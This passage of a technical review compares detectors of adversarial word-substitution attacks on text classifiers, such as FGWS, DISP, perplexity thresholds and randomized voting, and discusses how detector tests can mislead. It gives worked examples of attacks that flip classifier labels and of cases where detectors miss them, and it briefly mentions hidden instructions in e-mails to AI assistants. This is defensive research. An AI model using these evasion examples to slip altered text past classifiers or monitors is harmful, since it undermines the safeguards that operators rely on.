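Rare words alone do not show that a text is adversarial, so FGWS replaces them and checks how much the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops. Let φ(x) be the log frequency of word x in the training data, and let f(X)_y be the classifier's confidence that text X belongs to class y. FGWS has two thresholds, δ for word frequency and γ for the drop in confidence.

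1. The classifier labels the incoming text X. Call this label y.
2. Every word with φ(x) < δ becomes eligible for replacement.
3. For each eligible word, FGWS collects candidates: the word's synonyms in WordNet and its K nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public collection of word embeddings.
4. It picks the candidate with the highest φ and makes the replacement if this candidate is commoner than the original word. The result is a new text X′.
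5. The classifier processes X′, and FGWS flags X if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

Mozes and colleagues set K to the average number of WordNet synonyms per word, which gave 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2. The last step always measures the classifier's confidence in the class it chose for the incoming text. If that confidence drops enough, the detector flags the text, even if the label stays the same.

In one example, RoBERTa labelled the SST-2 review "first good then bothersome" negative with 74.5% confidence. The genetic attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", which changed the label to positive with 88.7% confidence. "Galling" is rare enough to be eligible for replacement, and FGWS replaced it with "annoying". The classifier then labelled the text negative with 91.3% confidence, leaving 8.7% for "positive". Confidence in "positive" therefore fell by 0.887 − 0.087 = 0.80, and FGWS flags the text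 for any γ below 0.80. FGWS did not need to recover "bothersome", because any common word with about the same meaning would do. On the same text, DISP replaced "then" with "that" and left "galling" in place, so the label stayed positive.

A poor replacement can cause a false alarm. One clean IMDb review contains the sentence "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd to any fan". FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", which is more common but not a synonym. Its other replacements included "win" for "consolation" and "editing" for "playback". The classifier's confidence that the review was positive fell from 99.4% to 49.9%, and FGWS flagged the review. FGWS can also replace names poorly. In a clean SST-2 sentence about a "tony hawk skating video", it changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch".

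FGWS can also miss an attack because the substitute is not rare enough. In an IMDb review of a horror film, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", which flipped the label. "Ancient" is about 20 times rarer than "old" in the training data (a log frequency of 5.06, compared with 8.03), but it still occurs about 160 times, so FGWS left the whole review unchanged.

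### Setting the two thresholds

Raising δ makes more words eligible, including both the attacker's substitutes and the writer's own words. To choose δ, Mozes and colleagues ran the prioritised attack on validation sets of 872 sentences for SST-2 and 1,000 reviews for IMDb. This attack is one of the two simple ones that they assume the defender already knows. They tried eleven values of δ, spaced at every tenth percentile of the log frequencies of replaceable words in the training data, and compared how well FGWS detected the altered texts at each value. They then used the same δ against all four attacks.

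The other threshold, γ, can be set using only clean text. Mozes and colleagues set it so that FGWS flags at most 10% of the clean validation texts. With stricter limits of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected 33.6% to 90.0% of the adversarial texts on IMDb and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit.

The new text X′ can also serve as a correction. Replacing every clean text with its X′ lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2.

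FGWS is unsuited to attacks that alter letters, as *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also notes. A misspelling is rare enough to be eligible for replacement, but FGWS also has to find candidates to replace it with. Common misspellings may have embeddings. In one clean review, for example, FGWS changed "cheesey" to "cheesy". A random-looking misspelling such as "delihgts" probably has neither an embedding nor a WordNet entry, in which case FGWS leaves it unchanged. A spelling corrector can still find candidates for it because it compares letters.

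### Replacing only unknown words

Naive word substitution is simpler still. It has no frequency threshold and replaces only words that never occur in the training data, each with a randomly chosen related word that does. Mozes and colleagues treat it as FGWS without the frequency guidance. They tested it only on CNN and LSTM classifiers, presumably because RoBERTa splits unfamiliar words into familiar pieces and so has no unknown words in the same sense.

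The table gives the F1 of each method in per cent, with naive substitution first and FGWS second.

| Attack | CNN, IMDb | LSTM, IMDb | CNN, SST-2 | LSTM, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.2 / 83.5 | 80.5 / 83.9 | 71.4 / 69.2 | 69.2 / 62.2 |
| Prioritised | 71.5 / 89.3 | 62.4 / 86.6 | 54.8 / 67.8 | 54.9 / 67.3 |
| Genetic | 37.9 / 83.5 | 34.3 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 60.3 | 51.2 / 62.8 |
| PWWS | 45.4 / 83.9 | 41.7 / 77.4 | 55.1 / 63.9 | 55.9 / 63.4 |

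FGWS has a higher F1 than naive substitution in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and higher restored accuracy in all of them. For example, the genetic attack reduced the CNN's accuracy on IMDb to 10.7%. Naive substitution raised it to 21.3%, and FGWS raised it to 68.5%.

Mozes and colleagues conclude that guidance by frequency matters, and the margins on IMDb support them. But FGWS also replaces rare words, while the naive rule replaces only unknown ones, and it chooses the most common candidate instead of a random one. The table suggests that much of its lead comes from replacing rare words too. If unknown words again count as zeros, only about 5% of the genetic attack's substitutes against the CNN on IMDb were unknown, so the naive rule could replace very few of them. With the random attack on SST-2, nearly half were unknown, and the naive rule has the higher F1.

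A third version, which replaced all rare words with random candidates, would show how much choosing the most common candidate adds. Some separate evidence suggests that this choice helps. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) presents a defence that also swaps in frequent synonyms, and reports that more frequent alternatives are better both at undoing an attack and at preserving the classifier's performance.

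### A perplexity threshold

Word counts ignore context. "Ancient" is an ordinary word, but "the same ancient killings" is an odd phrase. A language model, which estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it, can pick up such oddities. The usual measure is perplexity, which *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors for machine-written text, defines for a text x of T tokens as

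PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) )

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A model that considered 100 tokens equally likely at every step would have a perplexity of 100, and lower values mean that the text is easier to predict. The detector flags a text if its perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Perplexity measures how expected the wording is, which is not the same as whether anybody has altered it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short examples, scored with the language model GPT-2:

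| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

The misspelling stands out, but "This film is bad" also has a much higher perplexity than "This film is good", although both are ordinary sentences. A synonym that fits its context may raise perplexity by less than changing "good" to "bad" does, and some attacks favour such synonyms. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT, and in the experiments of Mozes and colleagues, the genetic attack used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the words around each replacement.

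Perplexity is also less sensitive to a single altered word in longer texts, because the formula averages over all tokens. Replacing a word with one that is 150 times less likely adds about 5 to the sum, ignoring the effect on later words. This raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence from 50 to about 64, but that of a 200-token review only from 50 to about 51, a change too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between reviewers. One remedy is to score short windows of text separately and use the highest perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this method for a related problem, e-mails containing hidden instructions to an AI assistant. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false alarms.

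A defender can set the threshold from clean text alone by fixing the false positive rate. Yoo and colleagues, who tested GPT-2's perplexity as a detector of adversarial text, compared all their detectors at a false positive rate of 10%. With labelled examples of both clean and adversarial text, a defender can instead choose the threshold with the highest F1. *ChatGPT or Human?* (2023) uses the same method to detect text written by ChatGPT, but flags low perplexity instead of high.

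### Random substitutions and a vote

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, observe that an attack such as TextFooler keeps each substitution because of its effect in combination with the earlier ones. Changing some of the words at random may therefore break the combination, while a clean text should keep its label. To test this, they blanked out 40% of the words in 1,000 AG News reports. A CNN still labelled more than 90% of the clean reports correctly, and it now gave the right label to half of the adversarial versions. Random synonyms worked better than blanks because they preserve more of the meaning.

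Randomized Substitution and Vote turns this observation into a detector:

1. It sets aside the commonest words in the training data, which it never replaces. In most of the experiments, these are the top 2%.
2. It makes 25 copies of the text. In each copy, it picks words at random, equal in number to 60% of the text's length (80% for IMDb), and replaces each with a random synonym.
3. The classifier processes every copy, and the detector adds up the logits for each class.
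4. If the class with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the incoming text, the detector flags the text and returns the voted class as the correction.

The synonyms come from WordNet and from GloVe embeddings adjusted to separate antonyms, with at most six per word from the embeddings. AG News reports average 38 words, so each copy contains about 23 random substitutions, and many of them are bad. In a published example, TextFooler changed the headline "Tabbed Browsing Flaws Detected" to "Tabbed searches mistakes Detected", along with several words in the report below it. This changed the CNN's label from "science and technology" to "world", with 54.2% confidence. In one of the detector's copies, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk", and another copy began "Tabbed explore mistakes detecting". The vote was still "science and technology", with 93.6% confidence.

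The bad substitutions differ from copy to copy, so their effects tend to cancel out in the sum. Accuracy on both clean and adversarial texts was lowest with a single copy, rose as copies were added, and levelled off at about ten. Replacing a larger share of the words also helped to undo the attack, up to about 60%. Protecting more than the top 2% of words made detection worse, because it left too many of the attacker's substitutes in place.

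Unlike FGWS, the vote has no confidence threshold. If the classifier's confidence drops from 99% to 55% but the label stays the same, the text passes. The defender also has no single setting that controls the false positive rate.

How much accuracy is lost on clean texts depends on how the method is set up. Wang and colleagues report that the vote lowered BERT's accuracy on clean AG News reports only from 94.9% to 94.6%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, sum the logits over eight copies with 40% of the words replaced and use the result as the label, without flagging any texts. With an ordinary BERT classifier, this lowered accuracy on clean AG News reports from 94.6% to 87.9%. After they trained the classifier on similar random substitutions, accuracy was 93.8%. The larger loss with the ordinary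 classifier could be because they used fewer copies than Wang and colleagues, or because they allowed a wider range of replacements, accepting any word with an embedding similarity above 0.5.

### What each detector needs

The four methods differ in what they require of a defender, as the table shows. The query counts include the query for the incoming text, which the classifier has to label anyway.

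| Detector | Word counts | Source of replacements | Queries per text | Tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive word substitution | only a list of known words | related words | 2 | clean texts |
| FGWS | yes | WordNet, GloVe | 2 | altered texts for δ, clean texts for γ |
| Perplexity | no | none, but a language model | none for detection | clean texts |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | yes, to find the commonest words | WordNet, adjusted GloVe | 26 | none at a minimum |

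The last entry is slightly too favorable. Wang and colleagues chose what share of words to replace and what share to protect based on results for AG News reports altered by TextFooler, so altered text did influence the published settings.

Researchers differ on how to classify FGWS. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, group it with perplexity as a detector that needs neither adversarial training data, nor access to the classifier's internals, nor a large number of queries. Yoo and colleagues list it as needing adversarial texts for validation. Both descriptions are accurate, since FGWS trains no model on altered text but uses some to choose δ. In their tests, Yoo and colleagues tuned δ separately on examples of each attack, which gave FGWS information that a defender facing an unknown attack would lack.

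FGWS also needs the classifier's confidence and the word counts from its training data. A company that rents a classifier may receive the confidence with every label but is unlikely to have the training data. It could use a general frequency list instead, as *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* does for its own substitutions. The company could still identify rare English words with such a list, but not common words missing from the classifier's training data, and unknown words made up much of the frequency gap on SST-2.

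## How are detectors tested, and what can mislead?

The same detector can score tens of points higher in one test than in another. The score depends largely on what counts as a detection, where the clean texts come from, whether failed attacks stay in the test, and the ratio of clean to adversarial texts. It also depends on the attacks, because many texts that researchers treat as adversarial do not fit the definition.

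### Words, texts and labels

Token-level F1, sequence-level F1 and restored accuracy answer different questions, and a detector can do well on one of them and badly on another.

If an attacker changes ten words in a 200-word review, and a discriminator flags two of them and no other words, its token-level TPR is 20% and its token-level F1 is 33%. But a defender who rejects every text with a flagged word would still catch the attack, so the discriminator's sequence-level TPR on a test of such reviews would be 100%.

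False alarms look rarer when counted per token than per text. A discriminator that wrongly flags one clean word in 200 has a token-level FPR of only 0.5%. If these errors fall independently, the chance of at least one in a clean 200-word review is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. In a 16-word sentence it is 8%. Real errors probably cluster in unusual reviews, which would lower the 63% figure, but a detector that flags a text on the basis of a single word will still raise more false alarms on long texts.

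Detectors can rank differently by restored accuracy than by F1. When Mozes and colleagues used the random attack against an LSTM on SST-2, naive word substitution had a higher F1 than FGWS (69.2% against 62.2%) but a lower restored accuracy (79.3% against 80.5%). A defender who discards suspicious texts would therefore prefer naive word substitution here, while one who corrects them would prefer FGWS.

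### One sample or two

To test a sequence-level detector, researchers need both adversarial and clean texts. Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to get them. In their Scenario 1, the researcher draws two separate samples, attacks the correctly classified texts in one, and uses the other as the clean set. In Scenario 2, the researcher draws one sample, attacks its correctly classified texts, and also uses the whole original sample as the clean set.

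In Scenario 1, the researcher chooses the ratio of adversarial to clean texts. In Scenario 2, the ratio equals the classifier's accuracy times the attack's success rate. BERT classifies 94.2% of clean AG News reports correctly, and the TF-adjusted attack succeeds on about 5% of those, so there is about one adversarial text for every 21 clean ones (0.942 × 0.05 ≈ 0.047).

This has a large effect on F1. Yoo and colleagues tested their own detector, RDE, which examines the classifier's internal features, on exactly this combination of attack, dataset and classifier:

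| Test set | TPR at 10% FPR | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, roughly balanced | 98.2 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Scenario 2, about 1 to 21 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 47.4 |

The detector is equally good in both rows. F1 halves because the same false-alarm rate now applies to 21 times as many clean texts as adversarial ones.

Mozes and colleagues used a single sample but removed this effect. For each set of adversarial texts, they drew an equal number of clean texts at random and computed the scores. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

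When researchers make the adversarial texts from the same sample they use as the clean set, each adversarial text has its original in that set. The two share a topic, an author and nearly the same length, so recognising any of these barely helps a detector tell them apart. With two separate samples, the topics, authors and lengths are similar overall only if the researcher draws both samples in the same way.

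A trained detector's test results can mislead if one version of a review is in the training data and another is in the test data, because the model may recognise the review instead of the alteration. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of over 1.5 million successful attacks, prevents this by keeping all versions of a source text in the same part of the data.

### Attacks that fail

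Most tests discard the attacks that did not change the classifier's label. How much they discard depends on the attack, as the success rates of Yoo and colleagues against BERT show (in per cent):

| Attack | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99 | 81 | 96 |
| PWWS | 97 | 57 | 87 |
| BAE | 64 | 14 | 61 |
| TF-adjusted | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Yoo and colleagues point out that a real attacker will probably have no access to the classifier and so will also send texts that fail to fool it. A mail filter can ignore these failed attacks because it labels them correctly anyway, but a company surveying its customers' opinions would still want to discard them.

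When failed attacks were added to the adversarial side of the test in a preliminary experiment, RDE's AUC hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted. Some of the failed attacks were almost identical to clean texts, so no detector could have separated them.

Including failed attacks in a test can greatly lower a detector's AUC. The AUC for a mixture of successful and failed attacks is the average of the AUCs for each, weighted by their shares of the attempts. RDE reaches an AUC of 98.7% on successful TF-adjusted attacks on IMDb, which are 11% of the attempts. If it could not distinguish the failed ones from clean text, its overall AUC would be 0.11 × 98.7 + 0.89 × 50, or about 55%. A low AUC in such a test may therefore reflect a high share of failed attempts rather than a subtle attack.

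Including failed attacks would probably favour a perturbation discriminator over FGWS. DISP's discriminator doesn't use the victim classifier, so whether a substitution fooled that classifier should not affect detection. FGWS flags a text only if undoing the substitutions lowers the classifier's confidence in the label it predicted, and undoing a failed attack will usually raise that confidence. This remains a prediction because the preliminary experiment covered only RDE and a simpler version of it.

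Discarding failed attacks also makes some tests very small. The random attack lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb by only about 6 points, so roughly 120 of the 2,000 reviews that Mozes and colleagues sampled became adversarial texts. A TPR of 80% measured on 120 texts has a standard error of almost 4 points. On SST-2, the TF-adjusted attack succeeded on so few sentences (about 80 of 1,700) that Yoo and colleagues left the combination out.

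### What F1 rewards

On a balanced test set, F1 depends only on TPR and FPR. Let there be N adversarial and N clean texts. The detector flags N × TPR of the adversarial texts and N × FPR of the clean ones, so

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

Putting this into the definition of F1 gives

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

Mozes and colleagues report a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 9.3% for FGWS against PWWS on IMDb. With these rates, the formula gives an F1 of 82.3%, which matches the F1 they report.

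The formula exposes some odd properties. A detector that flags every text has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, and its F1 is 66.7%. This beats the 62.2% that FGWS scored in the LSTM test above, although FGWS was obviously more use. At the other end, a detector that catches every adversarial text at an FPR of 10% has an F1 of 95.2%, so differences between good detectors squeeze into a few points. (RDE's 95.4% is slightly above this limit, presumably because the test set was only roughly balanced.)

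F1 on a balanced set also gives little weight to false alarms. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% scores 90.0%, while one with a TPR of 80% and no false alarms scores 88.9%. Most defenders would still choose the second, because clean texts far outnumber adversarial ones in ordinary use.

### When adversarial texts are rare

If a share π of all incoming texts is adversarial, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

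The detector in the earlier example, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, had a precision of 89% on a balanced test set. If only one text in a hundred is adversarial, its precision falls to about 7.5%. Of 10,000 texts, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean texts, so only 80 of the 1,070 flagged texts are adversarial.

| Share of adversarial texts | Precision, FPR 10% | F1, FPR 10% | Precision, FPR 1% |
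|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88.9 | 84.2 | 98.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 47.1 | 59.3 | 89.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 44.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

The last column assumes the TPR stays at 80%, which is generous because a stricter threshold normally lowers the TPR too. Even then, an FPR of 1% is too high when attacks are rare. If one in a hundred texts is adversarial, the FPR would have to be about 0.09% for nine out of ten flagged texts to be adversarial.

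A false positive rate of 10%, the usual setting in this literature, is too high for most uses. A mail filter would hold back a tenth of all legitimate messages, and a human reviewer would spend almost all day reading clean texts. Yoo and colleagues, who use 10%, say that the right value depends on the application and that the field should adopt a stricter standard as detectors improve. The 10% setting is easier to defend if the system corrects flagged texts instead of blocking them or sending them to a reviewer. FGWS's word replacements barely lower RoBERTa's accuracy on clean IMDb reviews, so false alarms there do little damage.

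A threshold also doesn't carry over perfectly to new text. FGWS's threshold γ was set for a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 10% on the validation texts, but the FPR on the SST-2 test set was 11.4%.

Detectors with nearly the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the thresholds that matter. For PWWS attacks on BERT and SST-2, Yoo and colleagues report an AUC of 86.7% for FGWS and 86.6% for RDE. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacks and RDE caught 54.3%.

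### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

All these scores depend on the assumption that the adversarial texts in the test really are adversarial. The Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB) makes it possible to check this on a large scale. Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attacks from two public software packages against BERT, RoBERTa and a related model called XLNet. They used three sentiment datasets (IMDb, SST-2 and tweets about climate change) and three collections of abusive comments. Each attack could make at most 500 queries per text, and TCAB includes only the attacks that changed the label.

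Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 (strongly negative or harmless) to 5 (strongly positive or strongly toxic). Asthana and colleagues counted a label as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3, or exactly on 3 for neutral tweets. By this rule, 67.6% of the texts kept their labels. About 81% did in each of the abuse datasets, compared with 52.4% on IMDb, 50.7% on SST-2 and 48.3% for the tweets.

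Some of these alterations plainly reverse the meaning. One SST-2 reviewer was "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and XLNet correctly changed its label from negative to positive.

The sentiment figures are probably too pessimistic, however. Asthana and colleagues do not report ratings for the unaltered texts, so their results do not separate the effect of attacks from ordinary disagreement among raters. Just 61% of SST-2 texts kept their label after an attack that only introduces misspellings, such as "amateirish" for "amateurish". Few readers would misjudge a review because of such a typo. More likely, many short reviews are lukewarm enough to get a median rating of 3, which counts as a lost label.

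Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, included the missing control by showing 378 people original as well as altered reviews. Participants labelled the reviews "positive" or "negative" and judged whether a computer had altered them. They labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews correctly, so the attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The table compares the two studies' results, in per cent, for the relevant attacks.

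| Text | Correct label, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Suspected of alteration, same study | Label kept on SST-2, Asthana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8 | 21.4 | not reported |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 43 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2 | 46.5 | 48 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | not in TCAB |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 31 |

The two studies' results for TextFooler differ by more than 40 points, but BAE came last in both. This contradicts Garg and Ramakrishnan, whose annotators found BAE preserved sentiment slightly better than TextFooler. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, that study had three annotators, so the larger studies deserve more weight.

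An attack can also preserve a text's label without preserving its meaning. Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether individual word substitutions preserved the meaning. For every attack tested, the workers tended to disagree that they did, whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, attributes some bad substitutions to attacks that take synonyms from WordNet, which lists them for every sense of a word, without checking which sense the sentence uses.

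Clumsy attacks make detectors look better than they are. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts before and after TextFooler and the genetic attack altered them. The checker found "a" or "an" before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. A detector could score well by learning this one mistake.

Attacks that change the meaning of a text can have the opposite effect. After BAE's edit, the review above is fluent and correctly labeled, but the test still counts a miss if a detector doesn't flag it.

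Human readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues had a TPR of 60.3% and an FPR of 21.4%. Their balanced F1 is 66.4%, slightly lower than the score for flagging every text, even though their judgments were clearly informative. Their average accuracy on the two kinds of text was 69.5%, close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler.

### Detecting and naming the attacks in TCAB

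Asthana and colleagues also trained detectors on TCAB. The simplest is a BERT model that classifies the whole text as clean or altered. The others feed BERT's output and hand-made features into a second model, either logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees. Some of these features cover properties of the text, such as unusual characters and capital letters. Others come from language models, including the text's perplexity under GPT-2, or from a target classifier's confidence and internal activity.

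The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of clean and altered texts that the detector classifies correctly. For attacks on RoBERTa, BERT alone, which reads only the text, scored between 87.1% and 93.9%, depending on the dataset. With decision trees and extra features that require access to the classifier, scores were between 90.5% and 97.3%. The gain was a few points, except on SST-2, where BERT alone was slightly better.

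The second task was to label each text as clean or as the product of one of eleven attacks (there were twelve, but two are versions of the same attack). Guessing would be right about 8% of the time, while the best models averaged about 68% for attacks on RoBERTa.

That result helps a defender who wants to know which tool an attacker is using. It also confirms that attack programs leave distinctive traces, which TCAB's detectors, like DISP, may have learned to recognise. The same attacks appear in TCAB's training and test data, so these baselines do not show how well a detector would work on a new attack.

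On the abuse datasets, a detector could also score well by recognizing toxicity instead of alterations. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments in these datasets, but they describe the clean comments as a random sample of the test set. In Civil Comments, the largest collection, about 8% of comments are toxic. A model that flagged all toxic comments would therefore catch the 81% of altered texts that human raters still found toxic and wrongly flag about 8% of the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 87%, close to BERT's 87.1%.

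The shortcut cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT still scored 90.2% on Hatebase, another of the collections, where 83% of all comments are toxic and the shortcut would fail. But the Civil Comments result alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise alterations.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Comparisons can mislead when methods differ in several ways at once, as research on attacks shows. TextFooler originally had a higher reported success rate than the genetic attack because its limits on acceptable substitutions were looser, not because its search was better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. The genetic search also needed far more queries, averaging about 3,200 per text against 77.

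Comparisons of detectors need similar care. On the same clean and adversarial texts, they should hold four things equal:

- **Attacks seen in tuning.** A discriminator trained on TextFooler and a rule tuned on another attack do not face the same test when TextFooler returns. Each detector should see the same attacks beforehand, and at least one attack in the test should be new to all of them.
- **False positive rate.** The thresholds should give the same FPR on the same clean texts, preferably 1% or lower as well as the customary 10%.
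- **Access to the classifier.** Some detectors read only the text, FGWS also uses the classifier's confidence, and TCAB's strongest baselines use gradients and activations from inside a classifier.
- **Query cost.** Each detector should have the same budget of queries per text, and the budget should include the cost of running any second neural network.

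## Does the trained discriminator beat the word-frequency rule?

On attacks that replace words with synonyms, the word-frequency rule (FGWS) has scored higher than the trained discriminator (DISP) in most published tests since 2020, including one by researchers who developed neither method. The size of the lead varies widely, and some of it may depend on how each test uses the words DISP flags to classify the whole text.

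### The 2021 comparison

Mozes and colleagues introduced FGWS in April 2021 and compared it directly with DISP, which they considered the best existing detector of word-level attacks. They attacked RoBERTa with four methods (random, prioritised, genetic and PWWS) on 2,000 IMDb reviews and all 1,821 sentences of the SST-2 test set. They counted only texts that fooled the classifier as adversarial, and repeatedly drew an equal number of clean texts at random. The table gives the results in per cent, with DISP first and FGWS second. The number of adversarial texts is estimated from the drop in accuracy.

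| Dataset | Attack | Adversarial texts | Accuracy under attack | F1 | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 120 | 87.3 | 73.6 / 86.6 | 89.2 / 91.0 |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 1,040 | 41.5 | 89.0 / 91.4 | 81.0 / 85.9 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 910 | 47.7 | 78.3 / 85.4 | 74.1 / 80.6 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 1,050 | 41.0 | 75.4 / 82.3 | 68.7 / 75.4 |
| SST-2 | Random | 140 | 87.2 | 74.4 / 71.0 | 86.6 / 90.0 |
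| SST-2 | Prioritised | 470 | 68.9 | 76.3 / 80.3 | 80.8 / 84.8 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 990 | 40.8 | 67.7 / 67.7 | 60.1 / 61.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 680 | 57.4 | 69.6 / 74.2 | 71.0 / 78.2 |

FGWS has a higher F1 than DISP in six of the eight comparisons, the same F1 in one and a lower F1 in one. Its restored accuracy is higher in all eight. The two detectors have nearly the same false positive rate (9.4% for DISP and 9.3% for FGWS on IMDb, 11.9% and 11.4% on SST-2), so a looser threshold does not explain the differences in F1.

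The trained discriminator beats the word-frequency rule by up to 13.0 points of F1, according to the paper's abstract. That figure comes from the random attack on IMDb, which lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only from 93.4% to 87.3%. Defenders have more reason to worry about the genetic attack and PWWS, which search for harmful substitutions. The discriminator's lead against the genetic attack is 7.1 points on IMDb and 0 on SST-2. Against PWWS, it is 6.9 points on IMDb and 4.6 on SST-2.

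FGWS's 13-point lead is probably not due to chance. It caught 83.5% of the roughly 120 adversarial reviews and DISP caught 63.6%, a gap of more than three standard errors. But the lead matters little, because so few reviews fooled the classifier that FGWS's restored accuracy is only 1.8 points higher than DISP's. DISP's only win, on random attacks against SST-2, is less certain. It caught 66.2% of them and FGWS caught 61.3%, a difference of about seven sentences. In the same test, RoBERTa was slightly less accurate with DISP's repairs than with no repair at all (86.6% against 87.2%), so the repairs must have introduced more classification errors than they corrected.

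F1 also understates the gap on IMDb for a defender who counts missed attacks. DISP missed 29.6% of the genetic attack's reviews, while FGWS missed 18.5%. For PWWS, the figures are 33.8% and 23.6%. On SST-2, both detectors missed about 43% of the genetic attack's sentences.

### Two sentences that PWWS altered

One SST-2 review describes "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa switched from positive to negative with 56.3% confidence. DISP replaced "a" with "the" and "impertinent" with "little" but left "odoriferous", and these changes restored the positive label with 79.3% confidence. FGWS put back both "smart" and "sweet", and confidence in the positive label returned to 99.9%.

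Another review reads "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist". PWWS replaced "magic" with "deception", "hard" with "laborious" and "resist" with "hold", and RoBERTa then classified the review as negative with 84.4% confidence. DISP replaced one of the three substitutes, "laborious", with "able", and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence. FGWS left all three substitutes in place and replaced "unmistakable", a word from the original review, with the more common "subtle". Confidence in the negative label rose to 97.8%, so FGWS missed the attack.

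The second example shows a weakness of relying on word frequency, since "unmistakable" is rare but harmless. DISP, which uses the surrounding words, left it unchanged. DISP's substitute makes no sense either ("unmistakable and able to hold"), but it still restored the original label.

### From flagged words to a verdict

DISP's discriminator marks individual words, but the comparison needs one decision per text. An early version of the paper, from April 2020, explains how the experiments turned the marked words into that decision, but the 2021 version doesn't. The instructions that Mozes and colleagues published with their code include commands for FGWS and naive word substitution but not for DISP.

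For that version, Mozes and colleagues retrained DISP with the code that Zhou's group had released. They trained separate models for IMDb and SST-2, training the discriminator and the embedding estimator for 25 epochs each. They then chose the pair of saved models that did best on validation texts altered with the random attack, which most resembles the word substitutions in the original DISP tests. To classify a text as adversarial or not, they had DISP replace the words it flagged, ran the classifier again, and counted the text as adversarial if the label changed.

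The 2021 experiments probably used a slightly different detection rule for DISP. Its false positive rate on IMDb was between 1.5% and 2.0% in 2020 but 9.4% in 2021, almost exactly FGWS's rate and just under the 10% limit that FGWS's confidence threshold was meant to enforce. The most likely explanation is that DISP was also given a confidence threshold, so a large enough drop in confidence counted as detection even if the label stayed the same.

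Under either rule, the verdict depends on the discriminator, the estimator and the victim classifier together, so DISP can detect an attack without identifying the altered word. In one horror-film review, for example, the genetic attack changed "old" to "ancient". DISP left "ancient" in place, but it edited several contractions and changed the reviewer's "not a repulsive film" to "not a good film". RoBERTa then returned to the correct negative label with 99.5% confidence.

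The reverse can also happen. In an SST-2 review from the 2020 version, the genetic attack changed "weird wacky and wonderful" to "weird loony and resplendent". DISP flagged exactly the two substitutes but replaced them with "l,l" and "too", and BERT recovered the positive label with only 62.1% confidence. With slightly worse replacements, the label might have stayed negative, and the test would have counted a miss even though the discriminator had flagged the right words.

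So the comparison measures how well each method's replacements undo an attack more than how well a trained model recognises altered text. A more direct test of the discriminator would flag every text that contains at least one suspicious word, but DISP might have looked worse on that test. The 2021 paper prints four clean texts with DISP's version of each, and DISP replaced at least two words in all four. These texts are not a random sample, since they illustrate when FGWS raises false alarms and when it does not. Running the classifier again filters out most of these mistaken detections, because replacing a harmless word rarely changes the label.

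### The 2020 results

The early version used BERT as the victim model, with the same four attacks and two datasets. It also included naive word substitution, which the published paper leaves out of its RoBERTa tests. The table gives F1 in per cent for naive substitution, DISP and FGWS, in that order.

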